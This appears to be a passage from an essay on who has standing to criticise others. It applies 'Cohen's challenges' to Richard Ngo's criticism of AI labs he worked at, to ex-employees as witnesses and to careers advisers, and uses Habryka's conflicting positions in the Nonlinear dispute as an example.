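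Ngo faces both of Cohen's challenges. In *What just happened?*, he calls the willingness to criticise one's own company in public a foundation of integrity for anyone who wants to influence the world. He worked at OpenAI from 2021 and didn't meet this standard, so Christiano could reply that Ngo had done the same. But Ngo admits this himself, writes that he is horrified by how "sycophantic" he used to be, and has since criticised both companies where he worked. By Todd's test he has standing, because his recent conduct fits the value he appeals to. His standing would be weaker if he had exempted himself, or had started to object only after losing a dispute with his employer.

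Former employees are also witnesses, so even those with a compromised past can report what happened and explain why it was harmful without first establishing a right to blame anyone. A jury may believe an accomplice's description of a robbery even if it doesn't want to hear the accomplice denounce the other robbers. If only people who had never worked at a lab could criticise one, the public would lose most of what it knows about labs.

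Cohen's second challenge is more awkward for people who never worked at a lab but encouraged others to. A careers adviser who sent graduates to OpenAI in 2018 can now say that the advice was wrong. But if the adviser condemns the graduates for following it, the graduates can fairly ask for an apology first.

The argument over Nonlinear is a clear example of the first challenge. When *Effective Aspersions* appeared in December 2023, Habryka called it premature. He said that Pace was working on a response, that readers should wait a week or two for the other side's evidence, and that nobody had shown him or Pace the post in advance. Commenters quickly pointed out that three months earlier he had defended refusing Nonlinear a week to answer. Habryka acknowledged that the two positions seemed at least somewhat contradictory and promised to discuss them after the response came out. About a year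 and a half later, TracingWoodgrains wrote that the response never had. Habryka was badly placed to complain about the lack of notice, but he and Nonlinear were both reasonable to ask for time to answer.
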